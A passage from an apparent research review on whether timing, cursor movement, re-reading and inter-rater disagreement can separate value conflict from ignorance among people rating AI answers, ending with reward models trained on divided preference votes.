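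The model also shows that ignorance can make a rater slower or faster. A wide initial spread makes thinking worthwhile if thinking produces information, as when a rater can recall half-forgotten facts or find the answer in the text. But a rater who has never heard of the drug and can't look it up gets signals that are almost pure noise, so $\alpha$ is very large. With $\alpha = 10$ and an initial variance of 1, one unit of thought lowers the variance only to 0.99. Unless he puts very little value on his time, he should guess at once, and his quick answer would look like the answer to an easy question.

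To test the model, Fudenberg and colleagues used data from 39 people who had gone without food for three hours and then chose between pairs of snacks. In a simplified version of the model, the boundary fell significantly over time for 36 of them. A more direct check, comparing the speed of correct choices and errors, was less conclusive. The researchers had to treat people's earlier ratings as the true values, so a choice counted as correct if it picked the higher-rated snack. Correct choices were significantly faster than errors for only 12 people and significantly slower for none. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that the others made too few errors to settle the matter. They also prove that, if the cost of time can vary freely, almost any pattern of boundaries is optimal for some cost. Raters tire and have quotas to meet, so the assumption of a constant cost is a strong one for them.

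### The trouble with reasoning backwards from speed

All of these models predict response times from their causes, while a developer with a log of rating times wants to infer the causes from the times. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object to this kind of inference in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. They were criticizing the claim that fast choices come from intuition and slow ones from deliberation, but the same problem affects any attempt to identify a mental process from speed alone.

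They imagine an experimenter who wants to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. If she offers excellent ales and cheap bourbons, most people strongly prefer the ale and choose it quickly. If another experimenter offers cheap ales and excellent bourbons, people quickly choose the bourbon. Each experimenter might conclude that people intuitively favour the drink they chose quickly, but both have only measured which of the drinks on offer people liked better.

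Krajbich and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish division of money and one that gave more to somebody else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. People chose the selfish option 64 percent of the time, and the gap was largest among those who chose it most often. When they estimated how much each person valued money for others and compared choices with equally strong preferences, the difference in speed disappeared, so it is not good evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

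Krajbich and colleagues repeated the exercise with 41 people who chose between 25 dollars now and a larger sum later. The full set of choices was well balanced and showed no reliable difference in speed. When the researchers kept only the trials on which the immediate money was especially attractive, immediate choices were faster, but the gap again disappeared after they accounted for preference strength. In another experiment, they used three levels of personal cost for contributing to a common pool. By varying the cost, they could reproduce, remove or reverse an influential earlier study's finding that generous people answered faster.

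Raters' response times can be misread in the same way. Raters may take longer to pick the candid answer to the patient because the kind answers in that batch were better written, so that most choices of the candid answer were close calls. A developer who sees the longer times might instead conclude that candour requires raters to overcome an impulse to be kind.

The remedy is to compare choices of equal preference strength, which requires measuring that strength without using response times. Krajbich and colleagues could estimate it because each participant made dozens of choices with known sums of money. A rater who sees each pair of answers once provides much less data. Even a good estimate would not distinguish a torn rater from an indifferent one if it reduced each answer to a single value.

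## Do laboratory experiments find different signs of conflict and ignorance?

In theory, a torn rater and an uninformed one may take equally long to choose, or either may be faster. Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015) made the closest direct laboratory comparison in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*. They asked whether people react to contradictory information as they do to missing information.

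### Missing information and contradictory sources

Participants lay in a brain scanner and bet on cards. Each deck held 100 cards of three types, for example 94 poker cards and six cards from two other games. A participant could take 3 dollars for certain or guess which type they would draw, which paid 10 dollars if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. They always knew how many cards of the first type there were. For the other two types, they sometimes saw both numbers, which were equal, and sometimes saw only the total. In the third condition, two sources gave conflicting numbers. The first source gave two cards of one type and four of the other, and the second gave four and two. A bet had the same expected value in all three conditions.

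The analysis covered 32 people, who each made 32 choices per condition and had 6.5 seconds for each choice. They answered fastest when they knew the odds. Missing information slowed them by 0.56 standard deviations (of each person's difference between conditions), and contradictory sources slowed them by 0.83. Pushkarskaya and colleagues also compared the two kinds of uncertainty directly and found that people were only 0.19 standard deviations slower with contradictory sources than with missing information, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.29$).

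The times may still have differed. With 32 people, a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.16 to 0.54, so contradictory sources might slow people slightly less than missing information or a good deal more. An experiment would need about 220 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19. The contradictory condition also put more numbers on the screen, so people might have spent any extra time reading. Response times did not rise reliably with the number of cards in doubt, which ranged from 6 to 94.

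The choices differed much more than the times. Out of 32 opportunities, people bet on the two uncertain types an average of 5.4 times when they knew the odds, 8.6 times when information was missing and 4.4 times when the sources disagreed. So they avoided bets with contradictory information and, unusually for such experiments, favoured bets with missing information. The researchers suggest that people may have favoured missing information because the chances of winning were low, or because it looked attractive beside contradictory information. A person's attitude to one kind of uncertainty didn't reliably predict their attitude to the other ($r = 0.29$, $p = 0.12$), although the 30 people in that analysis were too few to rule out a moderate link.

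The brain scans also showed a difference. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, fell as more cards were of unknown type. Activity in the left ventral striatum, deep in the brain, rose as the sources disagreed about more cards. Neither region responded reliably to the other kind of uncertainty. People's attitudes to the two kinds were linked to activity in two other regions, one in the prefrontal cortex and one in the right striatum. To guard against chance findings, the researchers looked for candidate regions in half of the participants and tested them in the other half. Only 2 of the 18 candidates for the amount of uncertainty passed. Splitting the participants was sensible but left very small groups, and Pushkarskaya and colleagues call for replication. If the result holds, people can process two kinds of uncertainty differently yet take about the same time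 over each.

However, contradictory sources create a form of ignorance, unlike the pharmacist's conflict of values. Suppose the rater reads in one leaflet that the patient must reduce his dose slowly, and in another that he can stop tomorrow. The rater wants only to keep the patient safe but doesn't know which leaflet to believe. Learning that one of them is out of date would settle the question. The card experiment therefore compares two forms of ignorance.

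The researchers similarly distinguish informational conflict, which only more information can resolve, from decision conflict, which a person can sometimes resolve by thinking harder. Further thought could not reveal what was in the deck, which may be why people took no longer to decide when the sources disagreed about more cards. By this reasoning, stronger value conflict should slow people down, but stronger disagreement between sources should not. However, the researchers' definition of decision conflict also covers choices between options that are about equally attractive, so even this difference in speed would not isolate value conflict.

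### Attributes that pull apart

In consumer research on conflict between things people care about, Fischer, Luce and Jia (2000), in *Attribute Conflict and Preference Uncertainty*, had people judge options described by several attributes. An option has high attribute conflict if it is good in some respects and bad in others, like a cheap flat in a dreary district. People took longer to judge such options and were less consistent when they judged the same option again. Very high or very low attribute values made judgments faster and more consistent.

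A flat with middling rent in a middling district has no attribute conflict, but people should still be slow and inconsistent in judging it because neither value is extreme. An observer who sees only response times and errors would therefore struggle to tell conflict from near-indifference.

Fischer and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the weights people give to attributes vary at random. Suppose a person rates an option by

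$$V = wx + (1-w)y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are its values on two attributes and $w$ is the weight of the first. If $w$ varies with standard deviation $s$, the rating varies with standard deviation $s|x-y|$. With $s = 0.1$, a flat that scores 0.9 for rent and 0.1 for location gets ratings with a standard deviation of 0.08. A flat that scores 0.5 on both always gets 0.5. The model also lets the curve that turns an attribute into a value vary, which could explain the inconsistency over middling options. The ends of such a curve are usually fixed, so variation in its shape affects the middle most.

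Random weights would also separate two raters with the same net preference. The earlier conflicted rater (pulls of +0.8 for candour and −0.6 for kindness) and the indifferent one (+0.2 and 0) both have a net direction of 0.10. Suppose the weight of candour, $w$, varies normally around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1. The conflicted rater's net direction is $1.4w - 0.6$, which is negative whenever $w$ is below 0.43, or about 24 percent of the time. The indifferent rater's is $0.2w$, which almost never changes sign. The conflicted rater should therefore reverse more often, but this prediction depends heavily on other noise being small, because a preference as weak as the indifferent rater's is easily overturned by anything else that varies.

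The longer times seem to contradict the earlier finding that people choose faster between snacks when each is better on a different attribute, but the tasks differ. A person rating one mixed option must settle on a number that reflects both its good and bad sides, while a person choosing between two options only needs one to seem better. Shifts in attention could slow the rating and speed up the choice. If so, the effect of value conflict on speed may depend on whether raters score single answers or compare pairs.

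Slowness and error were strongly correlated across items, but across people Fischer and colleagues found the usual trade-off between effort and accuracy, in which those who put in more effort make fewer errors. A slow answer may therefore point to a troublesome item or a conscientious rater. A follow-up study, *How Much Do You Like it?* (Luce, Jia and Fischer, 2003), again found that conflict between an option's pros and cons affected people's judgments. It also measured how wide a margin of uncertainty people placed around their own ratings.

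### Self-interest against cooperation

In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015) used such games to test whether slow decisions reflect conflict between self-interest and cooperation.

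In the first three studies, people who gave an intermediate amount took longer to decide than those who gave nearly everything or nearly nothing. Two further studies linked differences in people's decision speed to the conflict between their motives. When the researchers increased this conflict experimentally, people took longer and made more intermediate decisions. This shows that conflict can cause slowness, which a correlation alone could not show, but it doesn't justify inferring conflict from slowness.

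Two final studies separated conflict from reflection. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative, but it didn't change how conflicted they felt or how extreme their decisions were. A later review, *Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018), reports that manipulating conflict changed how extreme the decisions were, but not average cooperation or how intuitively people decided. If the same holds for raters, a tight deadline may change which answers they pick without making them feel less conflicted.

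Evans and Rand also pooled data from 1,454 people in one-shot games. Decision time again formed an inverted U, with the most selfish and most cooperative choices made fastest. Cooperators can therefore look fast or slow depending on which extreme is more common in the sample, much as Krajbich and colleagues found when they varied the cost of contributing.

Evans and Rand use "conflict" in a broad sense, which makes it harder to tell apart from ignorance. They count people with "weak or ambivalent preferences" as conflicted, and say that conflicting or ambiguous evidence slows a decision. Weak preferences are close to indifference, and ambiguous evidence is close to ignorance. A player who contributes half after a long pause may feel torn between greed and generosity, may not care much about the outcome, or may not have understood the rules. The review mentions a large study in which time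 pressure increased cooperation only among people who understood that keeping the money paid best, so misunderstanding does matter in these games.

People may also be slow because they look at more information. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* calls this the costly-information-search hypothesis. Someone who cares about the other player has to read that player's payoffs and think about the trade-off, while a selfish player can ignore them. Earlier studies described in *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas* fit this idea. People who cared only about their own payoff answered faster than cooperators, but also faster than competitors, who want to come out ahead of the other player. Competitors feel little conflict between generosity and self-interest, but they do need both sets of payoffs. Raters with broad concerns may likewise take longer because they read more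 of each answer, which could be mistaken for hesitation.

Researchers still use slowness as a direct measure of conflict. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, a study of public goods games on networks, treats longer decision times as a sign of more mental conflict. Its justification is that, in the drift-diffusion model, conflicting evidence makes the signal fluctuate more and therefore take longer to reach a threshold. But greater fluctuation alone shortens decisions in that model, as the earlier formulas showed.

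### Moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas are closer to the pharmacist's problem, since people choose between two things they care about. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) reports three studies, with 100, 80 and 284 people. Participants rated killing one person to save others on a four-point scale from totally wrong to totally right, then rated how much conflict they had felt.

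The researchers varied how strong the case for killing was. In the weakest scenario, the participant could push a stranger with a nosebleed into a pool so that the sharks would leave five other people alone. In stronger ones, the death saved 100,000 people, the victim was going to die anyway, or the victim was a man about to throw a grenade at five people. Approval rose with the strength of the case in all three studies. Depending on the study, either the grenade scenario or one in which a deadly virus threatened 100,000 people drew the most approval and the least conflict. Conflict was 0.26 to 0.97 standard deviations lower in these scenarios than in weaker ones. The shark scenario had the second-lowest conflict ratings, but they didn't differ reliably from those for the middle scenarios.

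People who disapproved of killing the man with the grenade felt more conflict than those who approved, but in the shark case those who approved felt more conflict. Conflict therefore depended on the combination of a person's leanings and the case. The same is presumably true of raters, so a developer can't treat conflict as a fixed property of a pair of answers.

Felt conflict and decision time were only weakly correlated. Only the study with 80 people timed the answer itself, from the appearance of the question to the response. The rank correlation between time and conflict was 0.28, so the two shared about 8 percent of their variation. People who chose either end of the scale reported less conflict than those in the middle, but those who answered "totally right" were not reliably faster. Some of them took a long time over the weaker cases without reporting much conflict. Timing began only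 after people had read the scenario, so it excluded any thinking they did while reading. Rosas and colleagues note that they didn't test whether people had understood the scenarios, so ignorance may account for some of the slow answers.

### Conflict and a burdened memory

Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, varied conflict and mental load separately to test whether people notice moral conflict without deliberate effort. Their experiments also give some evidence on whether conflict looks different from one kind of hard task.

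Each participant judged four dilemmas. In two, they decided whether to sacrifice a few people to save more, so the number of lives saved conflicted with the wrong of killing. The other two reversed the numbers. For example, participants decided whether to divert a runaway trolley from one person towards five, so both considerations favoured doing nothing. Before the decisive part of each dilemma, participants saw a pattern of dots to remember. Under high load, the pattern was five dots scattered over a grid of 16 squares, and under low load, it was four dots in a straight line. The three studies had 191, 141 and 151 people after the researchers excluded about a quarter of each sample, mostly for poor memory of the dots.

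Conflict lowered people's confidence. On a seven-point scale, those who refused to sacrifice the few were 0.66 points less confident than on the reversed dilemmas in the first study and 0.64 points less confident in the second. For those who accepted the sacrifice, the differences were 0.33 and 0.60 points. In the third study, both groups rated the conflicting dilemmas as harder and felt more conflicted about them, by about 0.6 points on each scale. Load had no reliable effect on any of these ratings and didn't change the effect of conflict. The combined data from all three studies favoured a model without an interaction between load and conflict by a factor of about 33.

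Load had no clear effect on decision times in the first study, but in the third it made people faster. Those who refused the sacrifice took 14.1 seconds under high load and 18.5 under low load, and those who accepted it took 15.7 and 19.0. Conflict had no consistent effect on decision times. The second study reports one significant effect, among people who accepted the sacrifice under low load, but its text and its table of average times are inconsistent about whether conflict made them slower or faster.

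Confidence varied with conflict but not with load, while the time people took, at least in the third study, varied with load but not with conflict. This is some evidence that combining measures can distinguish people who are torn from people who are under load. The exclusions weaken this evidence slightly, because the rules were stricter for the high-load group and may have left it with people who had better memories.

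A more serious limit is that remembering dots is not much like rating two very long answers. Gautheron, Quinton and Smeding (2024), in *Conflict in moral and nonmoral decision making*, point out that mental load differs from the difficulty of the decision itself. Long answers or vague guidelines make the task itself harder, and a rater has to work through that difficulty, while a person holding dots in mind has a reason to finish quickly. Białek and De Neys also took care to keep the load from interfering with reading, which is a large part of what makes a rating task hard.

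The third study also gives reason to be cautious about self-reports, because its ratings of difficulty and conflict correlated at 0.83. People seem to have used the two scales for almost the same feeling, at least for short dilemmas in which most of the difficulty came from the conflict.

The researchers suggest that the 2017 studies may have found no effect of conflict on response time because the measured time included reading the second part of the dilemma. In an earlier study, they started the clock after people had read the whole dilemma, and those who refused the sacrifice were slower when there was conflict. If reading two or three sentences can hide the effect, reading two full AI answers probably can too.

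### The path of the cursor

Response time is a single number recorded after a decision, but the movement of a cursor can show some of what happens while a person is deciding. In the usual set-up, the person clicks a button at the bottom of the screen and then moves the cursor to one of two answers in the top corners. Someone with no doubts should move in a fairly straight line, while someone drawn to both answers may curve towards the one they reject.

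Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues used this method in *The path of ambivalence* (2015) to study ambivalence, or having strong positive and strong negative feelings about the same thing. Participants judged topics as positive or negative. The ambivalent topics included abortion, euthanasia and organ donation, and the one-sided ones included sunshine, holidays and abuse. The researchers measured pull as the greatest distance between the cursor's path and a straight line to the chosen answer.

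The second study used pictures of food and drink. The ambivalent items were beer, hamburgers, chocolate and fries, and the one-sided items were bread, apples, vegetables and orange juice. All of these are familiar, so trouble calling them to mind is unlikely to explain any slow responses. The third study used words for both kinds of topic. Each cell in the table gives the average for ambivalent topics first and for one-sided topics second.

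| Study | Topics | People | Pull | Time of greatest pull (ms) | Response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abstract words | 49 | 0.55, 0.33 | 833, 703 | 1,475, 1,271 |
| 2 | pictures of food and drink | 38 | 0.44, 0.25 | 868, 674 | 1,518, 1,251 |
| 3 | both kinds, as words | 45 | 0.48, 0.19 | 952, 705 | 1,563, 1,241 |

In all three studies, the cursor moved further towards the rejected answer on ambivalent topics than on one-sided ones, by 0.88, 0.48 and 1.24 standard deviations. This pull also peaked later. Schneider and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that conflict unfolds differently over time, but much of it may only reflect slower responses overall. If we divide the average time of greatest pull by the average response time, the peak comes 56 percent of the way through for ambivalent topics and 55 percent for one-sided ones in the first study, 57 and 54 percent in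 the second, and 61 and 57 percent in the third. The size of the pull is therefore more informative than its timing.

Pull also provides information that response time doesn't. People who showed more pull were not reliably slower (the correlations were −0.08, 0.08 and −0.28 in the three studies), and people still responded more slowly to ambivalent topics after the researchers adjusted for pull. The researchers suggest that people may also be slow because they consider more aspects of a topic or become inhibited when they notice a conflict. Pull had no reliable correlation with self-reported ambivalence in the first study, but the correlations were 0.40 and 0.34 in the other two.

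These differences are averages over several topics, and a single path is a poor guide to one person's state. In the third study, the average pull for food words was 0.26 for ambivalent items and 0.14 for one-sided ones, but the standard deviation across people was about 0.24 for each. Many people's paths for hamburgers, an ambivalent item, must therefore have looked like other people's paths for apples, a one-sided item.

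For raters of long texts, it also matters when the movement begins. Schneider and colleagues showed the word only after people had clicked the start button, and discarded responses that took longer than three seconds. A rater of AI answers may spend minutes reading and move to a button only after deciding. The cursor may still curve toward the other option after such a delay, though. Białek and De Neys describe a 2013 study by Koop in which people read a moral dilemma before moving the cursor. Their paths still curved more when the dilemma involved conflict, and equally so whether they accepted or refused the sacrifice.

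### Would ignorance leave the same trace?

A person's cursor may curve towards the wrong answer without any conflict of values. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people matched faces to stereotypically male or female traits. When a face had both masculine and feminine features, the cursor was drawn towards both answers. Participants did not need to care about both answers, because the face itself gave mixed evidence. A rater who half remembers two facts about a drug, one favouring each answer, might well produce the same curve as the pharmacist.

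Complete ignorance could look different. A rater who has never heard of the drug has nothing to draw his hand in either direction. He may guess and move straight to a button, which would make him look confident. Or he may wait at the start and then move straight, in which case he would be slow but show little pull, unlike someone who is torn. These are guesses, because Schneider and colleagues didn't include unknown topics. Their second study used familiar foods, so ignorance is less likely to have caused the pull there, but the study doesn't show what ignorance would have done.

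The comparison also lacks topics that people feel nearly indifferent about. Sunshine and abuse are easy to judge because people's strong feelings about each all point the same way. Ambivalent topics evoke strong feelings on both sides, and the overall balance of those feelings is also weaker, so either difference could increase the pull. A topic that people find neither good nor bad would help to decide between the two explanations, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that future studies use new, neutral topics.

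The moral dilemmas have the same weakness. The reversed versions that Białek and De Neys used are easy, and people refused the sacrifice in at least 84 percent of cases. The experiments therefore show that conflict differs from a clear preference, which is much easier than showing that it differs from ignorance or indifference.

To separate the signs of value conflict from those of ignorance, an experiment would need to vary the two independently. None of the experiments described here does this, but two include useful parts of such a design. Gautheron and colleagues tracked the cursors of 42 students as they judged everyday actions, some with moral significance and some without. Each action came with a small or large gain or loss of money, which varied the conflict while the person's knowledge of the action stayed the same. Larger amounts affected decisions more, and moral decisions were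 more stable than others when the money favoured the opposite choice. A computer model of the task reproduced people's behaviour better when moral considerations influenced the decision earlier than when they had greater weight.

The card experiment shows how to withhold knowledge. A researcher could combine the two methods by asking people whether they would tell a white lie for money and hiding the exact sum on half the trials. Other trials would offer money for a harmless action, again with the sum shown or hidden. The researcher would have to match the four kinds of trial on how evenly people's choices divided. Otherwise, differences in preference strength could again be mistaken for differences in conflict. Trials with trivial actions and sums would add near-indifference to the comparison.

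If hidden sums produced waiting followed by a straight path, and known temptations produced a curve, cursor tracking would help somewhat to tell ignorance from conflict. If both produced the same curve, it would measure mixed evidence in general. A person may also avoid the trade-off. Gautheron and colleagues cite research in which people facing a painful trade-off stopped weighing the options and chose whichever was best on the attribute they found hardest to give up. Someone who refuses to lie whatever the sum would move the cursor quickly and straight in every condition, even if refusing was a way to escape the conflict.

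## What do timing, re-reading and disagreement show in annotation work?

A laboratory experimenter who creates a conflict or withholds a fact knows why people slow down. A developer who collects ratings of AI answers has only the ratings, and perhaps a log of how long people took and what they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset that includes such a log for people choosing between pairs of AI answers.

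### Reading with a cursor

PreferRead has 1,000 items, each with a prompt and two answers. Three hundred people recruited online judged ten items each, so three people judged each item. The prompt and answers together averaged 356 words. The screen blurred all the text except where the cursor was, and the software recorded how long the cursor stayed on each word. People picked the more helpful answer, then chose a reason from a short list, such as that it was more accurate or more concise.

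In 54 percent of trials, people returned to a section they had already left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38 percent, to the prompt in 26 percent and to the answer they rejected in 25 percent. Of those who re-read anything, 74 percent went back to the chosen answer last, which looks like a final check before submitting. About 18 percent went back and forth between the two answers, which the researchers call a loop.

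Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while loops were more common among raters who disagreed. Disagreeing raters also made slightly more moves between sections (2.56 against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Both groups uncovered almost the same share of the words. Although a loop always includes some re-reading, the first two findings are consistent if most re-reading is a quick check of an answer the rater already prefers, and looping back and forth is a better sign of doubt.

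These differences are small. The gap in moves is about a seventh of the standard deviation. With about 3,000 pairs of raters, the test result for reading speed implies a gap of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen rater from a disagreeing pair would read more slowly than one from an agreeing pair only about 53 times in 100.

The two groups also overlap. With three raters and two possible answers, every disagreement is a two-to-one vote. Each rater in the majority then agrees with one colleague and disagrees with the other, so the same reading time can count towards both averages. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.25, which implies that raters split on roughly 55 percent of the items, compared with 75 percent if they had tossed coins.

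Even a large difference between the groups would not show why one rater hesitated, because the researchers had no independent measure of the cause. They did not ask the raters how sure they were or whether they felt torn, and they did not test what the raters knew. A loop might come from the pharmacist weighing candour against kindness, or from a rater who has never heard of the drug and is looking for a clue. It might also come from a rater who has forgotten the first answer by the end of the second, or who is looking for any difference between two nearly identical answers. The researchers list both indecision and caution as possible explanations for a long path.

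If people re-read because the options are hard to tell apart, they should re-read more when the answers are alike. The researchers tested this by using a language model to measure how similar the answers were in meaning, and found no relation to re-reading. This is only weak evidence against near-indifference, because similarity in meaning doesn't show how hard the choice is. Advice to reduce a dose over six weeks and advice to stop tomorrow are similar in subject and wording, but one may be dangerous. Two very different recipes can be equally appealing. The researchers also report the test only for re-reading, although loops would have been the better candidate.

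De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as potentially low in confidence. But re-reading was associated with agreement in their own results, so a developer who discarded those ratings might lose some of the most careful ones. Re-reading is also partly a habit. Few people re-read in all ten trials or in none, and the rate varied widely between people. A developer would need to know how often a rater normally re-reads before treating it as a sign of anything, and ten trials give little evidence of that.

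The log may be more useful for showing what people didn't read. They skipped more words in the answers they rejected than in the ones they chose (about 22 compared with 16), mostly near the end. The researchers suspect that people often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading. If an answer's only warning about the drug is in its last paragraph, and the log shows that a rater never uncovered it, that rater was ignorant of what the answer said. The rater probably also chose quickly, so response time alone would have made the choice look easy.

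Cursor reading differs from ordinary reading, though. Some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. Moving the cursor back to check a sentence also takes more effort than looking back at it, so people may re-read more on an ordinary screen.

### Slow decisions and split votes

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compares decision time with disagreement, using 1,200 conversations in which an AI chatbot asked high-school students to explain their reasoning about maths problems. Experts judged whether each student had met one or two criteria for understanding the problem, which produced 2,100 yes-or-no decisions, each made by three experts.

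The raw times needed correction. The median was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours, probably because somebody had left a page open. The experts' individual medians ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds, so an ordinary time for one expert would have been slow for another. Burleigh capped each expert's times at that person's 95th percentile and converted them into standard deviations from that person's average. The time for each decision was the median of the three experts' corrected times.

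The experts split on 213 decisions, or about 10 percent. Split decisions took 0.93 standard deviations longer, and the correlation between time and disagreement was 0.32, so the two shared about 10 percent of their variation. The time difference is much larger than in PreferRead, probably in part because the times were corrected for individual speed and because taking the median of three people's times removes some of the chance variation in each.

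A developer still couldn't use time to pick out the split decisions reliably. If the times in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, and the developer flagged the slowest tenth of all decisions, about 31 percent of the flagged decisions would be splits. That is three times the usual rate, but the experts would have agreed on the other 69 percent. The developer also couldn't tell from a two-to-one vote with a slow median who hesitated, since the dissenter may have been the quickest of the three.

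Burleigh interprets a split between the experts as a sign that the conversation falls on the boundary of the criterion. This is plausible, and the narrow criteria left the experts little room for value conflict. But longer conversations take longer to score, and they may also contain more contradictory signs of what the student understood. Burleigh raises this possibility when discussing why AI models were less confident about decisions that took the experts longer. It applies equally to the experts' own disagreement, so some of the link between that disagreement and their scoring times may reflect the difficulty of the task.

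Another annotation project, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), found no link between labelling time and agreement. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets by the feeling they expressed. The time between one label and the next was nearly the same whether all three students agreed, two agreed or none did. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the largest increase in speed came before the sharpest fall in agreement.

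Agreement depended more on when the students worked. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. Two students also produced longer runs of the same label in later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. They suggest that coursework made the students spread these batches over more days. The students may also have been working side by side when they labelled tweets at nearly the same time, although the software did not show them each other's labels. Either way, much of the disagreement came from how the work was organised. Unlike Burleigh, the researchers did not standardise the times for each student, so they could have missed a weak link with speed.

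Disagreement may also occur at both extremes of speed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored AI answers, taking about two and a half minutes on average. Their scores differed by more than two points in 8 percent of cases. Those cases often involved a rater who gave several answers the same score after a very short time, or one who took over 1,000 seconds. The researchers suspect carelessness or lost concentration. An ordinary correlation could easily miss this pattern because it measures a steady trend from fast to slow.

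### What raters of AI answers disagree about

None of these timing studies examined what the disagreements were about. *Diverging Preferences* did, using two collections of AI answers to mostly real requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair, and also records decision times. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5.

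The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found divergence in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences removed many of the disagreements that near-indifference would explain.

They developed ten categories of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each collection. The table sorts these categories by likely cause. A pair could belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

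| Likely cause | What the answers differed in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value or taste | length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | format | 20% | 32% |
| | aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| | technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| | refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | one complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Missing knowledge or error | errors and invented facts | 14% | 24% |
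| | refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Underspecified task | reading of a vague prompt | 20% | 22% |

In one pair, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and no fact would settle which answer is better. In another pair, the question was how to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes, which are both methods for other problems. A rater who didn't know the mathematics could only guess or judge by style.

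Some categories could go elsewhere in the table. Whether an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be plain or technical depends on who is asking, so disagreement about complexity may come from a vague prompt. Raters can disagree about an error because some miss it, which is ignorance, or because they all notice it but disagree about how much it matters, which is a difference in values.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their coding supports this, but it probably overstates the role of preference, because they worked from the prompts and answers without asking the raters for their reasons. The text shows that one answer is seven times as long as the other, but not that a rater knows no chemistry. The coders may also have missed errors outside their own expertise. When three of them coded 50 new pairs from each collection,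 their agreement on the exact set of categories was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

The categories also describe disagreement between raters, so they don't show whether any one rater felt torn.

### What reward models learn from divided votes

The researchers then trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every rater's choice separately. For new pairs, they calculated the probability each model gave that a person would prefer the answer it scored higher. These are the averages for MultiPref.

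| New pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a preference | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% |
| Raters diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

Training on every choice made the model less certain in general, but it was still about as certain when raters diverged as when they agreed. It did better with ties. The model had therefore learned something about which answers people find equally good, but almost nothing about which answers divide them. The results for HelpSteer2 were similar, although the model was slightly less certain on diverging pairs than on agreed ones.

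This doesn't contradict the proof by Pukdee and colleagues, which concerns the best possible Bradley–Terry fit. A real model has to predict the choices for new pairs from their text. In practice, a reward model can fail to distinguish a divided vote from a united one, let alone show why raters were divided.

To keep that difference, the researchers gave each answer a range of scores. In their version, an answer's score follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the difference between two answers is also normal:

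$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters judging similar answers alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and 1.5 or more as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences are close to the actual ones.

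Suppose two answers have equal means and $\rho$ is zero. If each standard deviation is 0.2, the model predicts that 92 percent of raters will call a tie. If each is 1.5, it predicts 19 percent ties, with 24 percent of raters strongly preferring A and 24 percent strongly preferring B. A model that gave each answer a single score would show a difference of zero in both cases. The spread plays a similar role to valence in Flanigan and Si's model, except that the opposing pulls belong to different people.

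The researchers tested how well each model could tell diverging pairs from agreed ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. For the ordinary Bradley–Terry models, they treated a small score difference as the sign of divergence, and these models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The model with ranges scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted raters' choices as well as the ordinary models did. A third type of model, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better, but a developer who relied on these models to find divisive pairs would still make many mistakes.

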